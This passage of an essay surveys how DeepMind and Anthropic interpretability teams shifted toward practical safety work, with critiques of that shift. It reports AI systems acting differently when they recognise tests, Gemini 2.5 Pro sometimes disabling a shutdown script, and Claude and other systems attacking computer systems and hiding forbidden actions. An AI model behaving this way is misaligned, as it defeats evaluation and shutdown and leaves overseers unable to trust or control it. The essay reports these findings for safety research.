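In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that over the past year it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tests that stand in for the larger goal.

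Much of their reasoning comes from their work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. The team reduced the autoencoders' error in reconstructing activations, but couldn't tell what that meant for understanding a model. Practical tests were more informative. The researchers expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. The features were still useful for discovering unexpected things, such as whether a model recognises the name of a person or place.

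The post also describes an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They didn't need a full account of how the model recognised tests, and sparse autoencoders did no better than a simple steering vector.

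*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests that models combine some clear structure with a long tail of messier rules. Researchers have had most of their success with the clear structure, and the team expects to find more uses for it without explaining the rest. The paper also recommends trying simple methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

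Researchers can also test their understanding with proxy tasks, such as predicting what an intervention will do and then running it, as they did with the swaps in earlier sections. But the team holds research on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because the results may not carry over to the most capable models. Many of the most detailed circuits come from these smaller models.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

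Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the attribution graphs and the J-space work, announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. According to Lindsey, the team's main aim had long been to break models into interpretable parts and describe how they interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

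The team wants to monitor activations directly, partly because models' written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Another reason is the need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. To find out why, investigators often need to know what the model represented when it acted. The team also plans to continue basic research on how models think and generalise.

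Neither team gives the failures of patching as its main reason, but the change affects how much those failures matter. A monitor can be useful if it reliably detects a problem on new cases, even if researchers don't know the exact circuit. Explaining why a model did something requires stronger evidence, because a dormant path or a second valid circuit could lead investigators to the wrong cause.

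### The case for continuing to reverse-engineer models

Some researchers object that practical tests favour quick results over understanding. In the comments on DeepMind's post, one critic argues that people usually cannot predict how a major scientific discovery will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. DeepMind's team accepts that this might be true and says its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. The team wants some researchers to continue this work but thinks too many already prefer it.

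*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that the two goals are hard to pursue together. Researchers compare interpretability methods with simpler methods that don't have the same overhead, so the projects that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they explain anything. This is a risk when the score measures only detection or control, but a test can also require a correct prediction about a mechanism.

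Cammarata argues that fully reverse-engineering neural networks may be easier than researchers assumed when they turned away from it. Part of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model that helped convince the field that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable, which Cammarata attributes mainly to flaws in the architecture and weak tools. After ordinary design improvements, with the model's size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If language models are similar, researchers could study their neurons directly and use AI agents to run experiments on a large scale.

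With readable neurons, researchers would not need to train a substitute model that may compute differently from the original. Readable neurons would not prevent self-repair, though, or show which of several circuits is the right one. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, thinks the field first needs a clearer account of what a circuit is. One of the essay's proposals is to look for parts of a network that training strengthens or removes together, so that researchers could identify circuits without relying only on whether they match the model's answers.
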